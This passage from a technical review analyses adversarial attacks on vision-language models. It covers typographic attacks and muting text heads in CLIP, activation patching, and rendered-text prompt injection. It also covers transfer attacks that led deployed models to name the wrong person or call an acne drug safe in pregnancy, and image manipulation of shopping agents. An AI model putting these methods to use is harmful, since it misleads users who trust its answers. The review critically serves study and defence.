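Here $h_0$ is the starting value, $a_{\ell,i}$ the contribution of head $i$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ that of the layer's MLP. Apart from a final rescaling, CLIP maps $h$ linearly into the shared space, so the lead of "cat" over "goose" is also a sum with one term per component. Suppose the heads that carry the object add 0.03 to this lead and the heads that carry text subtract 0.05. The lead is then −0.02, and CLIP labels the image "goose". Without the text heads, the lead would be 0.03, though in a real encoder the result would differ somewhat because removing heads also changes the output of later layers.

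Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) used this decomposition to describe heads in words. According to Liu and colleagues, the method picks, one at a time, the text descriptions that account for most of the variation in a head's output. If the output varied mainly along the directions of "red", "green" and "blue", we would conclude that the head carries information about colour. We would then know what the head's output varies with, but not whether the model's answer depends on that output.

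A single head can still mix many features. The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier try to separate them. They turn an internal vector $v$ into a much longer vector $z$ with few non-zero entries, and then reconstruct $v$ from it:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}v+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\|v-\hat v\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$, where the second term penalises having many nonzero entries or large ones in $z$. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest entries. Each entry of $z$ is a candidate feature, and researchers name it by looking at the images that activate it most.

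Liu and colleagues modified this design so that every feature belongs to one head. Each head has its own encoder, and a common decoder predicts what the whole attention layer adds. One feature responds to mallards. Others respond to product labels, watermarks and engraved plaques, which have little in common except that they contain text.

### Switching off the heads that carry text

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, first looked for the layers where information about written words enters the class token. Using ImageNet photographs with a wrong label written on them, they trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a label from the class token after each layer. Probes for the object improved gradually from layer to layer. Probes for the written word did badly in the first half of the encoder, improved abruptly in the second half and exceeded 99% accuracy at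 the end. This happened in all five model sizes tested.

The responsible heads were identified by adding text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measuring what share of each head's attention to the patches fell on the text. A few heads, all in the second half of the encoder, had an unusually high share, and the probes for the written word improved sharply only after these heads.

High attention to text is only a correlation, so the researchers tested its effect by setting the class token's attention to itself to $\alpha$ in selected heads, leaving $1-\alpha$ for the patches. At $\alpha=1$, these heads pass nothing from the patches to the class token. Raising $\alpha$ weakened the attacks and lowering it strengthened them, which is good evidence that these heads carry the written word into the embedding.

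They then removed the contributions of up to 10.1% of a model's heads. In the CLIP model ViT-L, accuracy rose from 54.4% to 71.0% on a mixed set of real and synthetic typographic attacks (RTA-100), and from 61.8% to 76.4% on photographs of everyday objects with misleading sticky notes (PAINT). Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images fell only from 79.8% to 79.5%. The search had kept only heads whose removal helped on one synthetic set, so some improvement on that set was guaranteed. The gains on other sets are better evidence that the heads carry information about text in general.

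Liu and colleagues chose heads from their features, without using object labels. One of their measures, the *clarity score*, is the average similarity of the $N$ images that activate a feature most:

$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos\big(f(x_i),f(x_j)\big)$$

Images that activate a "mallard" feature resemble one another, while images that contain text usually don't, so a head whose features have low similarity scores probably carries information about text. A second measure, text attribution, estimates how much the patches with text contribute to each feature. The table gives accuracy in identifying the correct object, averaged over five CLIP models.

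| How the muted heads were chosen | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heads muted | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Hufe and colleagues' search | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Clarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

The 46.9-point gain in the abstract comes from one model on Disentangling, a set of only 171 photographs. The 5,000 synthetic scenes are more informative because there are more of them and they show text as neon signs, billboards, engravings and watermarks. The gain on those scenes was 18 to 19 points, most of the difference between the 57.7% and the 81.5% on ordinary images.

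To test whether muting heads helps simply by disturbing the encoder, Liu and colleagues muted 20 random sets of late heads in each model, each as large as the set chosen by clarity score. On average, this gained at most 7.9 points and made three of the five models worse. The best random sets still gained between 11.7 and 16.5 points, and in the largest model the best one came within 0.2 points of the chosen heads (12.6 against 12.8). The average is the fairer comparison, but the spread is a reason not to read too much into a single successful set.

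The location is also only approximate. The clarity ranking of individual heads had a correlation of 0.40 with the effect of muting each head alone in ViT-H, one of the larger models, and 0.71 in the smaller ViT-B. The heads could also be found without sparse features. Ranking them directly by gradients matched the measured effects better than text attribution did in both models. The separate encoders for each head did improve the clarity score, which worked much less well with features that mixed several heads.

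Scrambled letters produced nearly the same ranking of heads as real words, with a correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B and 0.79 in ViT-H, so the heads apparently respond to anything that looks like writing. But when Liu and colleagues used 100 different words, many of the heads' text features each responded mainly to a single word. The heads therefore seem to transmit text in general, while their features distinguish "goose" from "cat". This would also explain why muting the heads works for words that weren't used to select them.

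### Generative models and logos

Muting text heads had much less effect in models that answer in prose. Hufe and colleagues had expected this limit, because models such as LLaVA also use the patch vectors, which can pass information about the text to the language model without going through the class token. Liu and colleagues therefore set the selected heads' output to zero for every patch, but Gemma 3's accuracy on questions about pictures with misleading text rose by only about one point. Muting random heads worked about as well on the easy and medium questions. Muting the selected heads did better only on the hardest ones, with 28 more correct answers out of 3,166.

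Qwen3-VL also improved modestly, but InternVL3.5 did not improve. Retraining InternVL's feature dictionaries led to a partly different selection of heads, which the researchers take as a sign that the model has no localised text circuit. The method may equally have failed to find one. There is good evidence that CLIP's class token receives written words through a limited set of heads, but it doesn't follow that a generative model can be made to ignore written words in the same way.

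Muting these heads also removes legitimate reading ability, for instance for street signs, and Liu and colleagues leave that cost unmeasured.

Some additions to an image mislead the model without naming the target class. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) searched for text and graphical symbols that CLIP-like models associate with a wrong class because the two often appear together on the web. Some combinations reached a success rate of 100%, and some attacks remained up to 90% effective on other models. Mentioning such artifacts in the prompt reduced success by at most 15%.

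A logo without letters has no text for a model to misread as a class name, so reading alone does not explain these attacks. The typographic tests that switched off heads used written words, and a symbol may well affect the embedding through heads that normally carry information about objects. If so, switching off the text heads would not stop the attack.

### Distance between a picture of text and the text

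Text in an image can also be an instruction. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) tested whether a model is more likely to act on such an instruction when the picture's embedding is close to the text's. They rendered 1,000 prompts in twelve font sizes and used two embedding models to measure the Euclidean distance between the embeddings of each picture and its text, both scaled to length 1. They also counted how often GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B acted on the instruction. Across font sizes, models did so more often when the distance was smaller, with correlations ranging from −0.71 to −0.93.

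Each correlation is calculated from only twelve averages, and legibility affects both the distance and the rate. With the embedding model JinaCLIP, the distance fell from 1.27 at 6 pixels to 1.16 at 12 pixels, while Mistral's rate rose from 15.0% to 75.5%. From 12 to 28 pixels, the distance fell further to 1.09, but the rate stayed at about 75%. Without the two smallest sizes, the published averages give a correlation of only about −0.1 for Mistral, and Claude's correlation changes from −0.73 to about +0.8. So the distance mostly indicates whether the text is large enough to read.

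At a constant font size, distance also correlated with the rates across ten image conditions (between −0.72 and −0.89 for JinaCLIP). Heavy blur raised the distance from 1.11 to 1.24 and lowered Mistral's rate from 74.5% to 26.7%. But Mistral acted on 37.7% of the pictures rotated by 30° and 73.5% of the moderately blurred ones, although the distances were almost the same (1.15 and 1.16). Distance may be useful as a rough warning sign, but it cannot locate the cause, especially as the researchers measured it in separate embedding models, not in the models that acted on the text.

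### Invisible alterations

An attack that spreads small changes over all the pixels need not use the attention heads that carry text. It could activate the same features as natural photographs of the target, or it could activate a mixture of other features, as the superposition account from Stevinson and colleagues would suggest.

The evidence is indirect and mixed. Sabour and colleagues' altered images had natural-looking nearest neighbours, which suggests that altered images activate the same features as natural ones. Gorton and Lewis saw many extra learned directions become active under projected gradient descent, which suggests a mixture of features instead. The two studies used different networks and different attacks. Both results could hold for the same image if an unusual set of features added up to an ordinary-looking total.

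To settle this in CLIP, one could compare the features activated by real goose photographs with those activated by a cat photograph altered so that the model classifies it as a goose. If the altered photograph activated features that the real goose photographs did not, switching those features off would show whether the attack depends on them. An invisible attack probably acts through more attention heads than a written word does, because the optimiser can use any component that moves the embedding in the right direction.

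Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, traced invisible image alterations through the language model of Qwen2.5-VL. They altered 200 photographs within a budget of 16/255, aiming to make the model produce the caption "A coconut." They then used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final readout to an intermediate vector to rank all the words the model could produce at that point. If "coconut" moves up the ranking, the vector has presumably moved towards that meaning.

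The researchers sorted the images by how well a first attack on the encoder had worked and by whether "coconut" later appeared in the model's description. The table shows how far the rank of "coconut" shifted compared with the unaltered image. A negative number means the word moved closer to the top.

| Group | Images | Shift after the projector | Shift at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder attack worked, "coconut" appeared | 38 | −5,724 | −3,754 |
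| Encoder attack worked, "coconut" did not appear | 9 | −2,274 | −3,232 |
| Encoder attack did not work | 50 (of 153) | −3,619 | +1,580 |

Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the encoder shifts all images by a comparable amount and that the language model then amplifies or suppresses the shift. This conclusion goes well beyond the data. The first and third groups differ by definition in how well the attack on the encoder worked, so a difference between them can't be attributed to the language model alone. The first two groups allow a better comparison, and their shifts at the last layer are similar. In the first group, the shift became smaller inside the language model, which is hard to reconcile with amplification.

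Another result looks like a measurement fault. Once the word "A" was in place, "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th for all 200 images, altered and unaltered. The researchers call this an architectural constant, but different photographs should produce at least slightly different ranks. They acknowledge that their layer-by-layer results are correlational and that they could not get activation patching to work on this model.

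### Restoring the original activations

In *activation patching*, researchers run a model on two inputs and copy internal vectors from one run into the other. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) illustrates this with a picture of a puppy and a corrupted input that shows a goat. If copying one vector from the puppy run into the goat run brings back the answer "puppy", that vector carries information the answer depends on.

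For a set $S$ of positions, the patched vectors at a given layer are

$$\tilde h_i=\begin{cases}h_i^{\text{clean}} & i\in S\\ h_i^{\text{altered}} & i\notin S\end{cases}$$

and the later layers run as usual. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures the result with $\Delta$, the model's raw score for the correct word minus its score for an incorrect one. The *indirect effect* of a component is

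$$\mathrm{IE}=\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupt}}$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is 4 for the clean image, −2 for the corrupted one and 1 after patching. The patch then has an effect of 3, half of the total difference of 6.

Du and colleagues intervened in this way when they replaced colour tokens in a run on the original picture with those from the altered one. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*. They took questions that a model answered correctly with a clear photograph but wrongly after blur, noise or darkening. In the run on the degraded photograph, they then restored the clear photograph's visual tokens at one layer and checked whether the right answer returned.

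At the first layer tested in the language model, restoring all visual tokens repaired 92% to 100% of the answers. This was nearly guaranteed, because the rest of the input was the same in both runs. But by the last layer tested, restoring the visual tokens repaired at most 2%, while restoring the positions after the image, which hold the question and the answer options, repaired 99% to 100%.

| Model | Layers in the language model | Restoring text positions reaches half effect | Restoring visual tokens falls to half effect |
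|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 32 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Idefics3 | 32 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 32 | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| Mistral 3.1 | 40 | 13.1 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 28 | 12.3 | 14.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 36 | 14.1 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 48 | 22.0 | 26.4 |

The decimals come from interpolation between layers. In every model, the relevant visual information has reached the text positions between a third and just over half of the way through the model. Correcting the image after that is too late, because the later layers use the information that has already reached the text positions from the damaged image.

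The first column repeats a test in the reverse direction, so the two columns are not independent confirmations of this transfer. Putting clean text vectors into the damaged run and putting damaged visual tokens into the clean run both combine a damaged image with clean text. Between the two crossings, either the clean image or the clean text positions are usually enough to recover the answer.

A few visual tokens carried much of the repair. Bhutani and colleagues ranked each token by how strongly its change would affect the original answer $a$, given the damaged image $x'$ and the question $q$:

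$$r_i=\big(h_i^{\text{clean}}-h_i^{\text{altered}}\big)\cdot\nabla_{h_i^{\text{altered}}}\log P(a\mid x',q)$$

In LLaVA's vision encoder, restoring about 15 of 576 tokens in this order achieved half the effect of restoring all of them, compared with about 127 tokens in random order. An attack may therefore succeed mainly because of its changes to a few tokens, even if it changes all of them.

Within a model, the layer at which repair stopped varied by only 1.4 layers at most between types of damage. The researchers could predict this layer from clear photographs alone, by replacing the visual tokens with those of a grey image and noting where the model stopped needing the originals. For a model left out of the calibration, the prediction was off by 1.5 layers on average. These results suggest that the boundary depends mainly on the model, so it may also apply to invisible attacks, which the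 study did not include.

Bhutani and colleagues also found that probes and the logit lens could still read information from the visual tokens past the layer where restoring those tokens stopped helping. This further weakens the case for suppression in Qwen2.5-VL. Arokiaraj and colleagues place the change at around layers 15 to 18 of 28, but in the related Qwen2-VL, which also has 28 layers, visual tokens had lost most of their influence by layer 14. A real shift in the visual tokens at layer 15 could therefore come too late to affect the answer.

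None of these studies restores clean activations after an invisible attack. Wani et al. and Balakrishnan et al. measured distances, and Arokiaraj et al. read intermediate vectors. The intervention studies covered written words, recoloured objects and ordinary image damage. After an invisible attack, restoring every visual token at the language model's input must bring back the original answer, because the model receives no other visual input. It remains unknown how few of the encoder's heads, features or tokens one could restore and still undo the attack.

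## Whether the effect carries over to other models

The attack that replaced objects in Qwen3-VL's visual tokens used that model's own weights. Someone attacking a commercial service doesn't have its weights, so they have to alter the image using an open surrogate model, usually a CLIP encoder, and hope that the altered image also misleads the service's model.

### What two models have in common

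The usual reason to expect the effect to carry over is that similar training produces similar behaviour. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), networks trained on similar data with similar objectives learn to produce similar outputs from the same inputs, even if their internal vectors differ. For example, two encoders trained on captioned web images both had to tell cats from dogs, and they probably learned to use many of the same clues.

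If those clues include the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, an alteration that adds the pattern for "cat" should work on every encoder that uses the pattern. Superposition makes transfer less certain because an alteration may exploit how one network packs its features together, and another network may pack them differently.

Attackers can make an altered image more likely to fool other models by optimizing it against several surrogate models at once. A change that moves the image towards "cat" in every surrogate's embedding space is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one model.

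### Different regions and many tokens

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) splits transfer into two steps. The alteration first has to change the output of the attacked model's encoder, which may differ from the surrogate. The changed output then has to change the answer after passing through the projector and the language model.

To look for obstacles, they mapped which image patches matter most to different models and compared the top 20% of patches in each pair of maps. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of patches, the overlap is

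$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two random selections of 20% of the patches would share about 4% of all patches and together cover 36%, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about 0.11.

| Maps compared | Overlap of top patches | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (a CLIP-like encoder) and CLIP ViT-L | 0.156 | 0.157 |
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-B | 0.095 | −0.067 |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L | 0.112 | 0.032 |
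| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-B | 0.109 | 0.024 |
| LLaVA and a map guided by the image's description | 0.223 | 0.325 |

Most of these overlaps are at or near chance. The low overlap between LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L is odd because LLaVA-1.5 gets its visual tokens from a CLIP encoder of this type, so a difference between encoders is unlikely to explain it. Either LLaVA's language model relies on different patches from those CLIP uses to compute its single embedding, or the maps aren't really comparable. Only the SigLIP rows directly compare different encoders.

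The description-guided map marks the patches that contribute most to the similarity between an image and its description. It agrees best with LLaVA's map, but even there the overlap is 0.223, which means the two maps share only about 36% of their top patches, compared with 20% by chance. A masking test is better evidence that these patches matter, because covering them removed more of the original keywords from a model's caption than covering the same number of random patches.

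The second obstacle is that an object usually covers many patches, each with its own token, so an attack that changes only a few leaves the language model plenty of evidence for the original object. Zhang and colleagues found that VT-Attack, an earlier encoder-based method, affected only 41% of the patches most relevant to the description. In a photograph of a dog, it left much of the body unchanged, and in a portrait it missed the eyes and mouth. A scattered attack can also easily miss the few tokens that matter, since Bhutani and colleagues found that about 15 of LLaVA's 576 tokens accounted for half of a repair.

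Zhang and colleagues concentrated the changes on the description-relevant regions, and the resulting images misled other models, both open and commercial, more often than images from earlier encoder-based attacks did. This supports their diagnosis, but the comparison may not be quite fair. Their budget limits the average change across the picture, so pixel values in the important regions can change by more than ε. They also count any wrong answer as transfer, so they measure whether an image is pushed away from its meaning, not whether it is steered towards a chosen one.

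### Tests on deployed models

The main evidence on steering commercial models comes from Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. They used a set of public CLIP encoders to alter images so that the embeddings moved towards that of a chosen picture or text. They then gave the images to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. They chose an old, standard method to show how little an attacker needs.

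The threat model has three parties: an adversary who controls the image and sometimes the question, the model that answers, and an observer who reads the exchange. The observer is typically a user who sees an ordinary photograph and trusts the answer. The attack succeeds only if the answer serves the adversary and the observer notices nothing wrong.

To plan such attacks, the researchers imagine a *perception oracle*, an attacker who can show the observer one picture and the model another. Beyond that, the attacker can at most influence the wording of the question. Even this attacker can't make a model that can search the web name a living billionaire when a user asks who died today. But suppose the observer sees a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, the model receives a portrait of Elon Musk, and the question is "who is it?" The model correctly names Musk, and the observer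 concludes that he is dead. Real alterations only approximate the oracle, so they can't do anything it can't.

The table shows the results for three tasks. In the first, the researchers altered photographs of well-documented events, such as the Moon landing, towards the text "fake news" and asked whether they were authentic. In the second, they altered photographs of ten public figures towards one another. In the third, they altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, towards a prenatal supplement and asked whether it was safe in pregnancy.

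| Model | Event called fake (8 photos, 5 queries each) | Chosen wrong person named (90 images) | Right person not named (90 images) | Drug called safe (1 image, 5 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 22.2% | 84.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | declined | declined | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% | 100% |
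| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | declined | declined | 100% |

The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the photographs. It was larger for the drug packaging, at 32/255, because readable text makes the packaging harder to disguise. The Gemini row combines results from an image-generation version of Gemini for the events and from Gemini 3.1 Pro for the rest.

The paper's headline range of 22% to 100% combines results from different tasks. Gemini named the intended wrong person 22% of the time, while content filters accepted 70% to 100% of altered images whose originals they had refused.

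The identity test is the strongest evidence of targeted transfer, because a model would be very unlikely to name the intended person by chance in 22% to 54% of cases. The higher rates for failing to name the right person are harder to interpret, because they also depend on how often a model recognises that person in an unaltered photograph. All 90 images come from ten source photographs, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with 90 separate photographs.

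The "fake news" results probably overstate the shift in meaning. In one example, the model correctly replied that the photograph looked altered or synthetic. In another test, models could identify the manipulated image in a pair by its visible noise. Some models may therefore have called an event fake because of the noise rather than because the embedding had moved towards "fake news". Altering the same photographs towards an unrelated meaning would show how much of the effect depends on the "fake news" target. The paper also claims that every model except Claude was fooled in most cases, but Qwen was fooled in fewer than half.

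Attacks that transfer to other models seem to require larger changes to the image than attacks with full access to the model. At 4/255, the four models almost never named the chosen wrong person, whereas a white-box attack at the same limit completely replaced the main object in over a third of photographs. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. Some objects were easier targets, and altering an image of an Apple Watch towards a toy candy watch at 4/255 made most models recommend a cheaper Samsung watch instead. Zhang and colleagues concede that an attentive viewer might notice some of their alterations.

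Readable text was the main obstacle to the attack. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot worked much better. Five of the six models identified an article about the death of the actor Ahn Sung-ki as being about Musk in every attempt, even though Ahn's name was in the text. But the attack failed when the question directed the model to the text.

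Zhang and colleagues call their success rates strict lower bounds, because an attacker can test many images privately and publish only those that work. The claim is reasonable for a patient attacker who is free to choose the images. But Zhang and colleagues selected their source and target images by hand, so the rates may be too high for an arbitrary photograph.

They suggest that the alterations transfer because they contain recognisable pieces of the target. Starting from random pixels, they optimised an image towards the text "Elon Musk is smoking". The result contained a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette, as well as fragments of the words. Grok then used it to generate a realistic picture of Musk smoking. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because an alteration limited to 8/255 on a photograph has much less room for such pieces. If the explanation is right,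 a model that reports the target is partly describing what is in the image, though it is too faint for most people to notice.

Five of the six models came out between February and April 2026, and their developers have since released newer ones, so these rates may not apply to current products. Zhang and colleagues discuss malicious use outside research only as a future possibility. They reported their findings to xAI, which makes Grok, in February 2026 and say they received no reply.

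### An honest answer about the wrong picture

In these attacks, the model gives its best answer about the picture it perceives, so it isn't lying or breaking a rule. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training a model to be honest and to refuse harmful requests is irrelevant as a defence. The core of their argument is hard to dispute, because such training changes how a model responds to what it perceives. A model that mistakes an acne drug for a prenatal supplement is being honest when it answers that the drug is safe.

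"Irrelevant" is too strong, though. GPT-5.4 and Claude declined to identify people, which protected them in the test with public figures, although both gave Musk's name for the article about Ahn. An honest model can also expose the attack by explaining its answer. The researchers altered an image of a package of Tylenol, a common painkiller, to move its embedding towards Roaccutane, and asked Grok an open question about the drug's safety in pregnancy. Grok wrongly warned of severe harm to the baby, but it also named Roaccutane, which should alert anyone looking at a box of Tylenol. When asked for a single sentence, Grok no longer named Roaccutane.

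Training therefore can't correct the perception, but it can make a model more likely to describe what it sees, so the user can compare the description with the image. An attacker can suppress this description only if they also write the prompt.

### Attempts to change what a model does

Images meant to change a model's behaviour have transferred poorly to other models. Gupta and colleagues report that Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier tested images optimised to make vision-language models comply with harmful requests. The images had little or no effect on other models, even when optimised on eight surrogate models.

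Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, tried to make four open models output chosen phrases, such as "visit www.example.com". They optimised an image on two to four of these models at a time, used a separate network to turn it into faint noise limited to 16/255, and added this noise to ordinary pictures. Of 6,615 answers, 66.4% differed clearly in wording from the answer to the unaltered picture. Only 50 contained anything related to the chosen phrase, and two contained it word for word.

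BLIP-2, one of the four models, gave a third of the answers, and none of its 2,205 answers registered as changed. The other three models' answers registered as changed 99.5% of the time. The paper describes the BLIP-2 result as zero "drift", but "drift" here refers to the wording of answers, and BLIP-2's embeddings may well have moved.

Liu and Lao offer three possible reasons. Turning the optimised image into noise may have removed the part that affected BLIP-2. BLIP-2 halves the width and height of each picture and compresses it into 32 vectors, which may filter out the noise. Or the search may have favoured the other models from the start. They tested none of these, although they present compression as the explanation in their results section. Compression alone probably doesn't explain the result. InstructBLIP compresses images in the same way, yet the alterations in *Self-interpreting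 Adversarial Images* made it answer in Spanish 37% of the time, though with full access to the model and twice the budget.

An exact zero may also point to a fault in the experiment. In Wani and colleagues' tests, even JPEG compression changed 7.4% of answers. If BLIP-2 had given the same reply regardless of the picture, the result would also have been zero. Showing it a completely different photograph would reveal whether it was doing this.

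The study provides little evidence about transfer, because every model counted in these figures had been used as a surrogate in making the images it received. Liu and Lao tested only one image on an outside model, GPT-4o. The model mentioned distortions, read the original computer code correctly and did not produce the web address.

### Perception and behaviour

Gupta and colleagues explain the mixed record by where a change enters the model. Suppose one model computes its output as $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal vector for input $x$ and $w$ its readout. A second model stores the same information in different coordinates, with internal vector $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and readout $Q^{\top}w$. The two models give the same output for every input. A change $\delta$ to the input therefore has exactly the same effect on both:

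$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot Q^{-1}\phi(x+\delta)=w\cdot\phi(x+\delta)$$

A change $r$ added directly to the internal vector shifts the first model's output by $w\cdot r$ but the second model's by $w\cdot Qr$. If $Q$ is a random rotation and $r$ is the best change for the first model, the effect of $r$ on the second model is equally likely to be positive or negative. In a space with $H$ dimensions, the average size of this effect is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the original, or 3.5% for 512 dimensions.

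Their experiments mostly fit this prediction. They trained ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. Pixel alterations computed on some copies worked almost as well on the others, but changes to internal vectors rarely did. Internal changes did transfer between 13 versions of one language model, each with different further training. The internal vectors of these versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

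Their distinction between changing a model's input and changing its internal vectors can't explain why only one of the two kinds of image attack transferred, because both enter the model at the same place. They argue that text is the real input of a vision-language model and that an image acts more like a change to its internal vectors, because the language model only receives what the projector produces. If so, the alterations that misled GPT-5.4 and Grok should have failed. But an attacker who alters an image changes the pixels, and every model computes its own vectors from them, so by the equations above the attack changes the input. In that case, the images designed to make models comply with harmful requests should also have transferred, and they did not.

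Geometric alignment, the condition under which Gupta and colleagues expect internal changes to transfer, does not resolve this either. They compared the vectors that different models' projectors produced for 100 images and found no two models with similar vectors. The deployed models' projectors presumably differ from one another too, but the alterations misled several of those models.

The aim of the attack seems to matter more. Every vision-language model learns to map the features of a cat to the vectors its own language model uses for cats, so if altered pixels produce cat features in several encoders, each model will map those features to its own vectors for cats. An image that triggers forbidden behaviour needs vectors with an unusual effect on one particular language model, and nothing in another model's training would make the same pixels produce vectors with that effect on its own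 language model. Gupta and colleagues provide some support for this. When they skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the vectors directly against the language model, the attack transferred, which suggests that the projector was the barrier.

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish attacks on perception from attacks on behaviour, but they give two reasons why attacks on perception transfer. In one passage they attribute the transfer to low-level perceptual representations shared by different architectures, and in another to semantic concepts. Their optimised image contains pieces of Musk, which fits the second explanation better.

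This distinction covers more cases than the point of entry does, but not all of them. Text can change behaviour across models. Gupta and colleagues optimised nonsense suffixes for harmful requests on two vision-language models at a time, and the suffixes reached success rates of up to 100% on some other models but 0% on others. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that a picture of a written instruction can also change behaviour across models. All four models they tested could read, so the behaviour changed through something the models perceived alike. The account by Gupta and colleagues fits the nonsense suffixes better.

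Attacks on perception also fail often. The targeted identity attack misled Gemini in only 22% of cases, and at a perturbation limit of 4/255 it misled almost no model. Aiming at perception evidently makes transfer possible but not reliable. Neither account explains why BLIP-2's answers stayed the same even though it had been a surrogate.

### Agents that choose between images

An agent that shops or books for a user may act on a wrong perception before anyone checks it. Kang, Yeon and Singh (2025), in *TRAP*, tested a simple version of such a decision by showing a model four images side by side and asking it to choose one. They altered one of the images to try to make the model prefer it. They report a success rate of 100% for 100 images on each of three open models, LLaVA-1.5-34B, Gemma3-8B and Mistral-small-3.1-24B.

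The paper counts a success whenever the model chose the altered image in more than 25% of trials, the rate expected by chance with four options. It calls this a "majority threshold", but a model could pass it while choosing one of the other images almost three quarters of the time. A chart shows that success remained high under stricter thresholds, which is better evidence of a real preference.

The procedure also made success easier. After each round of changes, the researchers showed the image to the attacked model 100 times in random order, and they stopped once the model chose it often enough to reach the threshold. An image that the model was as likely to choose as any other would exceed 25% in about 45% of these tests, and the search allowed up to 20 rounds. Unless the reported rates come from fresh trials, some borderline successes could be due to luck. Because the attacked model's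 choices guided the search, the study demonstrates an attack by repeated queries, not transfer from a surrogate model.

It is also doubtful whether these images show semantic drift. Kang and colleagues redrew each picture with an image generator, guided by words such as "luxury" and "premium quality". They tried to keep its appearance similar but set no limit on how much each pixel could change. They had also deliberately made each starting picture unattractive. If the new version looks better, a person might prefer it too, and the model's choice would not be a mistake. The paper describes the changes as imperceptible to humans, but asking people to choose among the same four images would be a more relevant test.

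There is less evidence from ordinary pixel alterations, but it is closer to real use. Zhang and colleagues asked six models to choose between a $50 watch and a $440 Casio. All six recommended the Casio at first, then switched to the cheaper watch after the researchers altered its photograph towards a Rolex. They also gave ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, a screenshot of Amazon search results in which they had replaced one product photograph with one of a candy watch, altered towards an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended the candy watch as "more premium" than its competitors. Both alterations were made using open encoders, so the effect carried over to purchase recommendations, though each test used only one altered product. An agent that also read the product's title, price and reviews would have more chances to detect a mismatch with the image.

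## Detecting a manipulated image from its embedding

Moderation services and shopping agents receive images without the originals, so they cannot measure displacement or a change in semantic margin. Detectors instead disturb the received image and measure how much its embedding changes, compare the embedding with those of ordinary images, or check how well the image fits a long list of descriptions. A publisher can also hide a record of the image's meaning in the image itself so that later changes can be detected.

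### Disturbing the picture

If $f$ is the image encoder and $T(x)$ the received picture $x$ after the defender has added noise or another transformation, the latent drift mentioned earlier is

$$\tau(x)=\|f(x)-f(T(x))\|$$

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, divided this distance by the length of $f(x)$ and measured it for ordinary and altered images. Under weak noise, CLIP's embeddings of altered images moved less than its embeddings of ordinary ones, although earlier work on other classifiers had found altered images to be fragile. Xing and colleagues call this smaller movement *false stability*.

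For weak noise $n$, the embedding moves by about $Jn$, where $J$ again records how strongly each pixel value affects each embedding coordinate. If the noise values are independent and have variance $s^2$, the average squared drift is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Jn\|^2=s^2\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}^2$$

Adding weak noise therefore measures the encoder's overall sensitivity around the image it receives, and false stability means that this sensitivity is lower around the altered image than around the original. Xing and colleagues argue that the attack has already moved the image in the direction the encoder responds to most, and that random noise has little effect in that direction. But the same is true of random noise added to the original, so the argument doesn't explain the difference. Attacks may tend to end where the encoder's response has levelled off, but the derivation doesn't establish that.

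When Malik and colleagues increased the noise, they found the reversal mentioned earlier, with altered images drifting much further than ordinary ones. Xing and colleagues had already plotted a disproportionate rise in the drift of altered images, but Malik and colleagues tested for the reversal under more conditions and used it to build a detector. They found it with uniform and Gaussian noise, with changes to colour and geometry, and at attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. It also appeared in two CLIP models and when the attack targeted image features instead of the classification.

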